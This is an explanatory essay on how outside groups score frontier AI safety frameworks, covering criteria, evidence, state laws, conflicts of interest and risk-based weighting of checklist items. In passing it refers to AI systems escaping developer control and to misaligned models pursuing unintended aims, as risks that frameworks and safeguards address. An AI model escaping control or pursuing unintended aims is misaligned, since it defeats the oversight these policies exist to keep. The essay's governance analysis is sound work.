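# Checklist audits of frontier AI safety frameworks: designing the criteria and keeping the ratings consistent

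## What safety frameworks are and who scores them

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which a developer of the most capable general-purpose AI models explains how it will keep catastrophic risks from those models at an acceptable level. The usual concerns are chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and an AI system escaping its developer's control. Companies write and name their own frameworks. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, point out that no universal standard defines an acceptable level of risk, so each developer sets its own.

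Several outside groups have therefore begun to grade the frameworks. In a checklist audit, one or more readers go through each document with a fixed list of questions and give marks by stated rules. The hard part is getting two readers to give the same marks and keeping the marks comparable from year to year.

### What a framework contains

Alaga and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, identify four parts of a typical framework. Under risk identification, the developer describes how its models could lead to a catastrophe and sets thresholds, mostly in terms of dangerous capabilities. Under risk assessment, it specifies which tests will show whether a model has those capabilities. Risk mitigation covers the safeguards required at each threshold, including "red lines" at which the developer must stop scaling or deploying. Risk governance covers who makes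 decisions, who checks them, and what outsiders are told.

A conditional promise connects the parts. In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI was to reduce the risk to "Medium" through mitigations if a deployed model's capabilities rated above that level. The rating serves as the threshold that triggers the mitigations, which are the safeguards. As Alaga and colleagues summarise it, the rule specifies what the safeguards must achieve but not which ones to use.

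Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, want both the trigger and the safeguard in such a promise to be measurable. Their organisation, SaferAI, rates how AI companies manage risk. They call the trigger a key risk indicator and the required strength of the safeguard a key control indicator, and they expect the developer to explain why meeting the control indicator keeps the remaining risk tolerable. If the developer cannot reach the required strength, the framework should commit it to pausing development or deployment until it can.

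### Who has published one

Safety frameworks were already in use before the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 spread the idea. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the concept to 2023, when METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, first proposed it. Anthropic published the first framework that September, followed by OpenAI in December, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Magic, a start-up, in July. According to Alaga and colleagues, another 13 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, agreeing to produce frameworks before the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025.

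Many signatories published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running index, added NAVER, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI to the four early publishers, and had added Nvidia by December 2025, bringing the total to twelve. Six signatories were still missing then: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR also did not count IBM, because it had only summarised its existing governance practices, or Samsung, because its framework was for on-device AI.

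The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), with evidence up to June 3, lists Z.ai (Zhipu's newer name), Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek as still having no published framework, and advises Mistral to publish a full one. A scorer has to decide early how to treat such companies, since publishing no framework is a different failure from publishing a bad one.

The published texts also change. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy alone, from v1.0 in September 2023 to v3.4.

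### Why the wording now matters in law

Until 2025, a developer that broke its own safety framework risked little more than embarrassment. That has changed in the European Union and three American states, where legal duties take effect at different times.

The EU's AI Act puts obligations on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. A developer can show compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Stelling and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria for risk management. The American state laws instead require developers to post their frameworks on a public website, where outside scorers can read them.

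California was the first state to act. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Newsom approved on September 29, 2025, is now law. It requires a large frontier developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework that covers its internal use of its models as well as public releases. The Attorney General enforces the law, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025), and Stelling and colleagues give the maximum fine as $1 million per violation of the developer's own framework. They add that it is not yet clear exactly what counts as a violation. A developer that says only that it "may consider" pausing can hardly violate its framework by continuing, as it could if it had promised to pause. A criterion that separates binding from discretionary wording therefore now also bears on what an Attorney General could enforce.

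New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that lawmakers removed an audit requirement from the act after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence.

Illinois kept the audit requirement in its AI safety law, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and have it audited start on January 1, 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as substantially harmonised and a de facto national standard, because the big developers operate in all three.

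The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, shows in detail what such a law requires. It applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with over 10²⁶ computing operations. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including capability thresholds, mitigations, third-party assessment, the security of model weights, and internal governance. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material modification, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

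A third party with no financial interest in the developer conducts the audit each year, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where and why it has deviated, and how good its internal controls are. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

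Definitions of "catastrophic" also differ widely. The Illinois bill sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Alaga and colleagues set it at 10,000 or more deaths or at least $100 billion in economic costs, and call their threshold somewhat arbitrary. A framework that satisfies one definition could miss most of the harms the other covers.

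California returned to the subject on September 9, 2026, with two acts about auditors. The first (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by January 1, 2028 how to designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. In court, an audit to a recognised standard will be relevant but not conclusive evidence. The scheme is voluntary for developers and the act takes effect on January 1, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

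The companion act, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), is stricter: the state must open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that day only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". SB 813 defines that term as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts such audits on behalf of a third party. A group that scores published frameworks on its own initiative would probably fall outside these definitions. However, AB 1405 has its own definition, which a scoring group with paying clients should read before 2029.

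None of the American laws provides for grading how ambitious a framework is, so someone else has to judge the strength of its promises. Under the Illinois bill, the test is whether the document describes the developer's approach to the ten matters and whether the developer does what it says. NYU Stern summarizes the audits as confirming compliance with the companies' own standards. A developer that sets weak thresholds and meets them could therefore get a clean report, and fear of fines gives developers some reason to set weak thresholds.

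### Three jobs called auditing

"Audit" can mean scoring a document, checking whether a developer kept its commitments, or testing whether its safeguards work. Each requires different evidence, as with OpenAI's 2023 rule that only models with a post-mitigation risk score of "Medium" or below could be deployed.

A person scoring the document judges, from the text alone, whether the rule is clear about what counts as above "Medium", who decides that and what must follow. A compliance auditor asks whether OpenAI ran the tests before a particular launch, what the results were, and whether the mitigations were in place on the day. This requires test records, meeting minutes and staff interviews. A safeguard tester needs access to the model itself to attack the mitigations, for instance by trying to coax weapons instructions past its filters.

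A developer's success at writing safety rules, following them, or building effective safeguards is only weak evidence of success at the other two. A developer can write a strict rule and ignore it, or follow the rule exactly and still release a filter that a determined user can bypass in an afternoon.

The literature uses "audit" for different jobs. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, reserve the term for rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, together with evaluation of their systems and practices, based on deep access to non-public information. They sort audits into four assurance levels by how little the auditor has to take on trust, and consider the top two not yet feasible. Their definition covers safeguard testing and compliance auditing (the Illinois audit is mainly the latter), but not scoring a public document.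 Alaga and colleagues, however, list an "audit" as one way to apply their grading rubric, with an auditor who sees confidential material and talks to key personnel, so in their usage even grading a framework can draw on inside evidence.

A checklist audit of published frameworks is document scoring, which requires the fewest resources of the three jobs and is the only one that can be done without anyone's permission.

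### The parts of a checklist, and the main examples

A criterion is a checklist item that receives its own score. SaferAI, for example, uses the criterion "The developer has a dedicated executive risk officer". The checklist also needs anchors, which are written descriptions of what earns each score, so that raters know how to score a framework that mentions a vaguely similar role in passing. The anchors might give full marks for a named post with described powers and a quarter of the marks for a bare mention.

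Anchors can also be general enough to apply to every criterion. Alaga and colleagues wrote one such set, in which a C means the framework satisfies the core aspects of a criterion but leaves notable areas for improvement. They concede that graders may struggle to tell neighbouring grades apart.

A criterion's weight is how much it counts towards the total. SaferAI assigns weights in advance, while the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, leaves weighting to its reviewers' discretion. Alaga and colleagues assign no weights, and list this as a limitation of their rubric because the criteria are unlikely to matter equally. Raters read the evidence and give the scores. The Institute's index averages the grades of seven raters, all outside experts.

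| Exercise | What it scores | Items that receive a score | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaga and colleagues' rubric (2024) | A framework, and how likely the developer is to follow it | 7 criteria, spelled out in 21 indicators | A to F, six grades |
| SaferAI's ratings (Stelling and colleagues, 2025) | The text of a framework | 65 weighted criteria | Percentage |
| Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index (Summer 2026) | A developer's safety practices as a whole, framework included | 6 domains, informed by 37 indicators | A to F without E, averaged as 4.0 to 0 |
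| AI Lab Watch | A developer's safety practices as a whole | – | – |

The dashes are there because Stelling and colleagues give no criteria count or scale for AI Lab Watch in their comparison, which places it beside the Safety Index as a broad assessment of developers. Unlike the rest, the rubric of Alaga and colleagues is a proposal. Its sample grades are for made-up frameworks, and some of its questions, such as whether the staff who implement a framework have the power to do so, cannot be answered from a published text.

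The headline counts of 21, 37 and 65 are not directly comparable, because only SaferAI scores every item on its list. For twelve frameworks, that came to 780 separate judgements, each with a supporting quotation and a reason. Alaga and colleagues' graders would give seven grades per framework, and the Institute's reviewers give six per company, using the indicators to organise the evidence.

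## Deciding what to score and against which standard

Before writing any criteria, an auditor has to decide which documents count as evidence and what standard developers should meet. Both decisions greatly affect the scores. Anthropic scored 82% in a 2023 assessment by a group of researchers and 35% in SaferAI's 2025 assessment, and it ranked first both times. The two groups had read different documents and applied different standards.

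### Which evidence to admit

SaferAI now scores only the text of the framework. Its first ratings, from October 2024, also counted research papers and model cards, the reports that developers publish alongside a new model. Stelling and colleagues explain the change mainly on grounds of fairness, because big companies publish far more than small ones and would benefit if everything counted. They add that a framework is a standing commitment, while a model card records what the developer did for one model. If a company's 2022 research paper describes open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has listed in advance, but its current framework never mentions the practice, it is not obvious that the company still deserves credit for it.

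Narrowing the evidence also leaves real safety work out of the score. Campos and colleagues, who wrote the risk management method behind SaferAI's criteria, cite the model card of OpenAI's GPT-4o as a foundation for a structured search for unknown hazards. OpenAI still scores 0% for identifying unknown risks, because its current framework contains no commitment to such a search. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), Google DeepMind made a similar objection, that SaferAI's report left out some of its safety efforts. This objection is fair if readers take the score as a measure of how safe a company is, but much weaker if they take it as a measure of what the company has publicly committed to do.

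An auditor who accepts any public document as evidence has to find the relevant ones. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected each company's main documents by hand, then ran the same automated search for every pairing of company and indicator and read the pages it returned. They don't call their evidence exhaustive, because companies take documents down or bury them several layers deep. A company can therefore score zero because the auditor missed a page.

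They also excluded leaks and press reports, so that companies would control their scores by choosing what to publish. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, uses investigative journalism to learn about practices that companies have not disclosed.

The Institute also sends companies a survey, which had 35 questions in 2026. Five of the nine companies answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, and three of those four are the only companies with an overall F. The survey therefore adds evidence mostly about companies that already do well. The Institute also counts taking part as one of its indicators. It cannot check official statements, so it has to assume they are true.

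Giving auditors confidential access would solve some of these problems. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a safety test, or whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result. But developers currently grant access through one-off contracts and can influence the audit's timing, its scope and the publication of its findings, so an auditor with access may learn more but be less independent.

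The choice of evidence also determines how an audit treats a company without a framework. SaferAI leaves such companies out. The Institute's panel gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- for safety frameworks although neither has published one, and explained that the rating largely reflects Chinese regulation. DeepSeek, another Chinese company without a framework, got an F.

### How scope changes the ranking

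Meta and Google DeepMind show how much can depend on these choices.

| Assessment | Evidence | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Framework text | 21% | 20% |
| AI Lab Watch | Safety practices as a whole | 5% | 20% |
| Safety Index 2026, overall | Public documents, press reports and survey | D+ (1.32) | C (2.01) |
| Safety Index 2026, frameworks only | SaferAI's indicators and evidence, graded by the Institute's panel | C- | C |

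Meta scores one point higher on the framework text but much lower in the two broad assessments. A reader who wants to know which company takes more precautions would get opposite answers from SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, though neither has necessarily made a mistake.

Scope cannot explain the last row, though, because the panel had SaferAI's indicators and evidence and still put Google DeepMind ahead. The panellists could weight the indicators as they liked, and by June 2026 they were reading newer frameworks from both companies. A one-point lead is also too small to support a conclusion. SaferAI's criterion on covering the risks known from the literature carries 5% of the overall score, so raising one company's score on it from 50% to 75% adds 1.25 points to its total.

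The order had also changed between SaferAI's own editions. Semafor reported that Google DeepMind had twice Meta's score in October 2024 and that Meta had since overtaken it. Between the two rounds, SaferAI dropped model cards and research papers from the evidence, added criteria, and changed the scale, which was out of 5 in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, the post that introduced the first ratings. Semafor was therefore wrong to report that SaferAI had run "the same analysis" both times. Meta did improve, since it published its framework in February 2025, but Google DeepMind probably also lost credit for research that no longer counted. To separate the two effects, someone would have to score the 2025 frameworks under the 2024 rules.

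### Where the standard comes from

SaferAI takes its standard from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed catastrophic risks for decades. An auditor can then defend a criterion by pointing to an industry where the practice already works. But the practice may not work for AI, because an aircraft's hazards stay fairly stable over its life, while an AI developer has to prepare for capabilities that nobody has seen yet. Stelling and colleagues concede that managing AI risk well may require methods that don't exist.

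An auditor could instead hold each company to the best practice among its peers. METR has compiled the elements that published frameworks share, such as set times for evaluations and a process for updating the policy, and an auditor could turn that list into criteria. No company could call those criteria impossible to meet. However, the companies would collectively be setting their own standard. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Under a pure peer standard, full marks for a pause commitment would have become easier to earn as those pledges weakened.

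Government guidance avoids this. On October 27, 2023, the UK government published 42 recommended practices in nine categories, and six companies released their safety policies the same day at its request. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, a Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence study by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, is an early example of scoring policies against such guidance. Fifteen researchers gave each company 2 points for a practice it met, 1 for a practice it may have met and 0 for a practice it failed to meet. Anthropic got 82% of the 84 available points, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

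The researchers scored companies against the government's list of practices, so nobody could accuse them of inventing demands to suit themselves, but they also inherited any problems with the government's wording. All six companies met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety", which the researchers took as a hint that the wording was too vague. Anthropic lost points on data controls partly because it seems to have thought the government meant users' data, not training data in general.

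A legal text is the most authoritative source of criteria. METR (2025) sets out a safety and security framework under headings that follow the EU's Code of Practice, from risk identification to the promotion of a healthy risk culture, and an auditor could write criteria under the same headings. Regulators and insurers can use a score against the law, but it does little to distinguish between companies that do more than the law requires, because they all get full marks. The Future of Life Institute gives its panel the relevant provisions of the EU Code and the American state laws as background, and tells the panellists not to treat them as a grading rubric.

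Any source the auditor picks will suit some companies better than others. In its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), the Institute admitted that it was scoring Chinese companies on self-governance and information-sharing, norms that are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, while China already regulated advanced AI by law. Cohere has the lowest score in SaferAI's ratings, perhaps partly because it wrote a different kind of document. METR observes that Cohere's framework emphasises domain-specific risks instead of focusing solely on catastrophes.

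Frontier AI has no settled standard, so the auditor has to decide what to score and which standard to score it against. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares the frameworks with risk management standards to recommend what future standards should contain.

### Why SaferAI's scores are so low

Stelling and colleagues report scores from 8% to 34% for twelve developers on 65 criteria, with a median of 18%, in the later version of their paper. An earlier version, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, gives a range of 8% to 35% and a median of 18.5%. Both versions describe frameworks from 2025, and SaferAI has since updated its online ratings.

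On SaferAI's scale, a developer gets 50% on a criterion for addressing it moderately, with adequate information and important gaps. It gets 100% only for meeting the highest possible standard. A framework that was decent throughout would score about 50%, so these scores are not as poor as they would be on an exam.

Some criteria also require things that no developer has done. One requires a developer to state its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept, as a probability and a severity for every risk. For economic damage, a developer could do this by promising to keep the yearly chance of causing more than $500 million in damage below 1%. All twelve developers score 0% on this criterion. They also all score 0% on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish, although such a promise requires no new science.

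The peer ceiling helps separate these cases. It is the total a developer would get by matching the best score any of the twelve earned on each criterion, and it is 54% (52% in the earlier version). So a developer at the median could gain 36 points by copying its competitors. The remaining 46 points are for things that nobody in the group has put in a framework.

The gap between the median and the peer ceiling varies a lot by subject. In risk governance, which covers, for example, risk committees and internal audit, the median is 20% and the ceiling 75%. In risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting tolerances and thresholds, the median is 17% and the ceiling 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have failed to adopt governance practices that banks and airlines have used for years, whereas the methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. That seems plausible, but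 the scores alone can't prove it, because companies may prefer not to publish a number that someone could hold them to.

Each score against an aspirational standard needs to appear beside the score a company could reach by adopting its peers' best practices. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a company is ignoring available practices or has run into an unsolved problem. The aspirational score is still worth keeping because it doesn't rise when the whole industry lowers its ambitions.

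### Presence, quality and observance

The main objection to a checklist audit is that it rewards a company for having a commitment, even if the commitment is weak or the company doesn't keep it. Some of SaferAI's ratings support this objection. xAI scores 50% for leadership's commitment to managing risk, based on a statement that it "seriously considers safety and security" and some warnings about what AI could do. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. The two judgements are months apart, but a company can write a statement like that at any time with almost no effort.

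Auditors can partly account for quality by grading the substance of a commitment and splitting up criteria. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews test results and advises the company's leaders. SaferAI gives OpenAI 90% for having an advisory committee, but only 50% for having a body that can challenge management, because the leaders can decide without it. A checklist that covered only whether such a group existed would miss that difference. Even so, a rater sees the group's powers on paper and can't tell whether its members are competent or whether anyone listens to them.

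Whether a company follows its framework is harder to score. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card. Stelling and colleagues cite this case and accept that rating frameworks could encourage "safetywashing", in which a company looks safer than it is. They reply that commitments are a starting point. This has some merit, since outsiders could call the missing model card a broken promise only because xAI had promised to share results.

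They also suggest that a safety team too weak to get strong promises into a public document may be too weak to influence decisions inside the company. If so, a framework's quality would be evidence of the company's conduct. This is a guess, and they say future work should compare documented commitments with actual practice. Strong promises could also be a poor guide to conduct. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five leading developers, and such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because fewer people will press them to deliver.

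Wang and colleagues come closest to testing whether companies follow their safety frameworks, although they instead studied the voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House from 2023 on. They divided eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company runs a programme to detect insider threats, and scored 16 companies on public evidence up to the end of 2024. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13.3% for Apple to 83.3% for OpenAI.

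A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no sufficient public proof that a company had kept a commitment, and for most of the commitments the companies had never agreed to publish any. The scores therefore don't show that the companies broke almost half their promises. The lack of public proof probably lowers scores most for the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model, since a company has good reason not to describe its defences. Eleven of the 16 companies score 0% on weight security. The average score for it is 17% in the paper's abstract and 22.9% in its results section, and the individual scores the paper reports fit the 17%.

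High scores can mislead too. The 16 companies average 92.2% on marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of them don't make models that produce either, and most of that half got full marks for a duty that hardly applied to them. An auditor should record "not applicable" separately and leave it out of the average. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues credited constructive steps regardless of contradictory behaviour to keep the baseline consistent. So scoring conduct instead of promises doesn't solve the presence problem if the auditor gives a point for a single good deed.

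Brundage and colleagues go further and conclude that public disclosure cannot settle such questions. They recommend an assurance level equal to the best of current practice as the baseline for frontier AI, and a higher level for the most advanced developers, in which the auditor relies less on the company's word. This is the right answer to the objection about whether companies observe their commitments, but only for auditors with inside access. Someone who has only read the frameworks should call the result a score for published commitments, and shouldn't let anyone present it as a safety rating.

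### Writing to the checklist

Stelling and colleagues publish all their criteria and weights, and tell each company what would raise its score. They want companies to copy good practice, so up to a point they intend companies to write to the checklist. But changing the text is much easier than changing the practice. A company could add a paragraph about an executive risk officer in an afternoon and gain marks for it without giving the officer any real say. Care-home ratings provide evidence of this kind of gaming.

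Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming. Publishing the criteria makes more sense than keeping them secret, because secrecy would prevent outsiders from checking the scores and companies from knowing what to improve. To make gaming harder, auditors can reserve high marks for details that would embarrass the company if false. "We have a risk officer" is hard to disprove, but if a company promises to publish each of the officer's decisions, employees and journalists can check whether it does. Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditing could turn into "a checkbox exercise". Auditors can cause this themselves if they stop asking whether a ticked box still means anything.

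### Conflicts of interest

SaferAI has disclosed that it helped G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, with its framework. G42 came third in the earlier version of the ratings, with 25%. It scores 90% for external audits and 90% for its management-level risk committee, a criterion on which no other company scores above 25%.

G42's marks may well be right, since it names the posts that sit on its committee and commits to an external audit every year. But an organisation that advises on a framework knows what its own checklist rewards, so its client could score well even if nobody deliberately inflates a mark. The advisory relationship also affects how the other eleven companies look, because the peer ceiling uses G42's mark wherever G42 scores highest.

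An auditor that helped write a framework should at least disclose this to its readers. SaferAI also publishes the reasoning behind every score, so a sceptic can check G42's scores one by one. It would be better still for an outsider to score any framework the auditor helped write, and for the auditor to publish the peer ceiling with and without that framework.

Other audits give readers less information about the graders. The Future of Life Institute chose its panellists partly because they had no conflicts of interest, but it keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't check whether a panellist was unusually generous to one company. Six of the fifteen people behind the 2023 scoring against the UK's practices are anonymous.

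Auditors also stand to gain from more audits. Two of SaferAI's authors, Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos, are among the many co-authors of the paper by Brundage and colleagues, which calls for rapid growth in the number of audit providers. For auditors that companies pay, the paper recommends mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people move between developers and audit firms. A group that scores published frameworks without payment needs the last two less, but it should still disclose its funders, its past clients and any scored company where its raters have worked.

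## Weighting criteria by risk and combining the scores

An auditor has to decide how much each criterion counts and how to combine dozens of marks into one rating. Stelling and colleagues arranged SaferAI's 65 criteria as a tree with four main dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Each dimension contains groups of related criteria, and some groups divide again. The four dimensions count equally. The team set the weights below them using its own judgement of what matters for managing risk.

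### Effective weights

SaferAI publishes each criterion's weight within its own group, which is a poor guide to how much the criterion counts overall. A criterion's effective weight, meaning its share of the total score, is its weight within the group multiplied by the weights of every level above it. For example, coverage of known risks makes up 50% of its group, the group makes up 40% of risk identification, and risk identification makes up 25% of the total, so the criterion's effective weight is 5%.

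| Criterion or group | Calculation | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of known risks | 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50 | 5.00% |
| All assurance processes | 0.25 × 0.50 × 0.30 | 3.75% |
| Policy of pausing if safeguards fall short | 0.25 × 0.65 × 0.20 | 3.25% |
| Board risk committee | 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.50 | 2.50% |
| Executive risk officer | 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.167 | 0.83% |
| Not interfering with outside findings | 0.25 × 0.50 × 0.10 × 0.15 | 0.19% |

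Coverage of known risks counts about 27 times as much as non-interference. A company that went from 0% to 100% on non-interference would gain less than a fifth of a point, so the ratings give companies almost no reason to promise it.

Assurance processes, the safeguards against a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend), also look underweighted. The group gets 3.75% of the total, and a separate criterion on how strong those safeguards must be gets another 1.5%. The median mark for the group is 6%, so a company with that mark loses about 3.5 points. Stelling and colleagues note that some researchers consider loss of control particularly severe. If they are right, 3.5 points is a small penalty for having almost no plan to prevent it.

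Two of SaferAI's criteria currently have no effect on companies' scores. They cover third-party verification of containment measures (security against theft or escape of a model) and of deployment measures (safeguards against misuse). For each type of measure, SaferAI averages a company's marks on the other criteria, but uses the verification mark instead if it is higher. This is meant to let companies reach the same goal in different ways. However, no company has more than 25% for verification, and every company with any marks for it has a higher average on the other criteria. For example, OpenAI's 25% for verification of its deployment measures doesn't affect its score, because its average is already 40%. An auditor who checks the weights against real scores will catch cases like this, which are easy to miss in the scoring rules.

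Several criteria on the same theme can also give it more total weight than any one of them has. Nine of SaferAI's criteria concern outside reviewers, testers or auditors, and their effective weights add up to 10.5%. The overlap may be deliberate, since validating a risk model and auditing a company are different jobs, but a company with one good outside partner could earn marks for it under several criteria. For indices that combine many measures into one number, the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre co-wrote, recommends checking what overlapping indicators measure as well as how strongly they correlate, because two correlated indicators can still capture different things.

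Even a criterion's effective weight doesn't show how much it influences the ranking. A criterion on which every company scores 0% can't separate them, however heavily it is weighted. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) gives the example of a dean who weights publications, teaching and administrative work equally. If the three are unrelated and the variance of the publication marks is seven times that of each of the others, publications explain 78% of the variance in the total, and the other two explain 11% each. Correlation also distorts the result. If all three have the same variance but good teachers tend to be good administrators, publications lose influence.

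SaferAI's ratings have a milder version of this problem. Governance scores range from 7% to 49%, but scores for risk analysis and evaluation range only from 5% to 28%. Judged by how closely each dimension varies with the total, governance and treatment each account for about 31% of the spread between companies, identification for 20% and analysis for 17%. Psychometricians call these shares "effective weights", a term an auditor should define when using it. SaferAI's equal weights therefore don't give the four dimensions equal influence on the ranking. This is no reason to change the weights, because if companies are all similarly bad at analysing risk, that dimension shouldn't separate them much.

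### What weighting by risk would take

If the purpose of a framework is to prevent catastrophes, the natural weight for a criterion is the harm that would get through without it:

weight ∝ H × u

Here H is the expected harm in a risk domain, such as biological weapons or loss of control, calculated as probability times severity, and u is the share of that harm left uncontrolled if the criterion fails. Some criteria, such as having an executive risk officer, affect several domains, so the auditor adds up H × u across those domains. The auditor then divides each criterion's result by the total for all criteria so that the weights add up to 100%.

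Some invented numbers show how this would work. Suppose misuse has a 1% chance each year of killing 100,000 people, which is 1,000 expected deaths, and a framework without deployment measures leaves 30% of that risk, or 300 deaths, uncontrolled. Suppose loss of control has a 0.01% chance each year of killing 100 million people, which is 10,000 expected deaths, and a framework without assurance processes leaves half of that risk, or 5,000 deaths, uncontrolled. Assurance processes should then count about 17 times as much as deployment measures. A second auditor who thinks loss of control is a hundred times less likely would replace the 5,000 with 50, and should give deployment measures six times the weight of assurance processes. SaferAI weights deployment measures at 4.4% and assurance processes at 3.75%.

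So the two auditors could agree about every safeguard and still produce opposite weights, because they disagree about a probability that nobody can measure. Stelling and colleagues found that no company publishes probability or severity scores for its risk models, so an auditor can't take H from the companies' own estimates either.

The shares left uncontrolled are just as hard to estimate. An airline can learn from a long record of accidents how much a particular check reduces risk, but AI has no comparable record of catastrophes. A framework may also omit a safeguard that the developer does have, so the auditor would have to estimate the extra harm that results from leaving a safeguard out of the document, which is a stranger quantity than the harm that results from not having the safeguard.

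Safeguards also depend on each other, which a list of separate weights can't capture. The OECD explains that a weighted sum only makes sense if the trade-off between any two indicators doesn't depend on the rest. In its counterexample, the air pollutants sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, ammonia and ozone together damage plants much more than the sum of their separate effects. Similarly, a promise in a safety framework to test models every few months is worth little if the company has no threshold at which the results would change anything, so u for the testing criterion depends on the score for the threshold criterion.

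For now, precise risk-based weights would give a false impression of knowledge. Auditors can instead sort the criteria into three or four bands of importance, with equal weights within each band, much as American nuclear regulators sort inspection findings by risk significance. They could also score each risk domain separately. Many of SaferAI's criteria cover all risks at once, so a single mark combines a company's plans for cyberattacks with its plans for loss of control. With separate marks, readers who worry mostly about one risk could apply their own weights.

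### Where the weights could come from

According to the OECD, weights are value judgements even when a statistical method produces them. In practice, the audit's designers have to choose whose judgement to use and how to ask for it.

The simplest way to set weights is to ask experts how important each criterion is. But experts can call every criterion very important, and their answers don't measure how much of one they would give up for another. Budget allocation forces them to choose by having each expert distribute 100 points among the criteria. The auditor then averages the results. The OECD recommends this method for at most 10 to 12 indicators, because longer lists overwhelm people. An auditor with 65 criteria can still use it by having experts divide points at each branch of the criteria tree. No branch of SaferAI's tree splits more than six ways, so experts could make about 30 small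 allocations, and the auditor could multiply the shares along each path to get each criterion's weight.

Budget allocation may also lead experts to reward urgency instead of importance. An expert who thinks companies are neglecting loss of control might give it extra points for that reason alone, and the weight would be out of date once companies stopped neglecting it.

In swing weighting, experts imagine a framework that scores 0% on everything and choose the criterion they would most like to raise to 100%. That improvement gets 100 points, and they score every other one against it. If a full pause policy gets 100 and a board risk committee gets 40, the pause policy should count two and a half times as much. This suits a weighted average because, as Paruolo and colleagues explain, the ratio of two weights is the rate at which one criterion can substitute for another. The experts must keep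 0% and 100% as the endpoints. The best mark any company has for seeking out unknown risks is 10%, and if experts imagined improving only that far, they would give the criterion far too little weight.

In another method, the analytic hierarchy process, experts compare criteria two at a time and say how many times more important one is than the other, on a scale from 1 to 9. Each criterion appears in several comparisons, which makes it possible to spot contradictions, such as an expert who puts A above B, B above C and C above A. Comparing every pair of 65 criteria would take 2,080 judgements, compared with six for SaferAI's four dimensions, so the method is only practical for a few criteria at a time.

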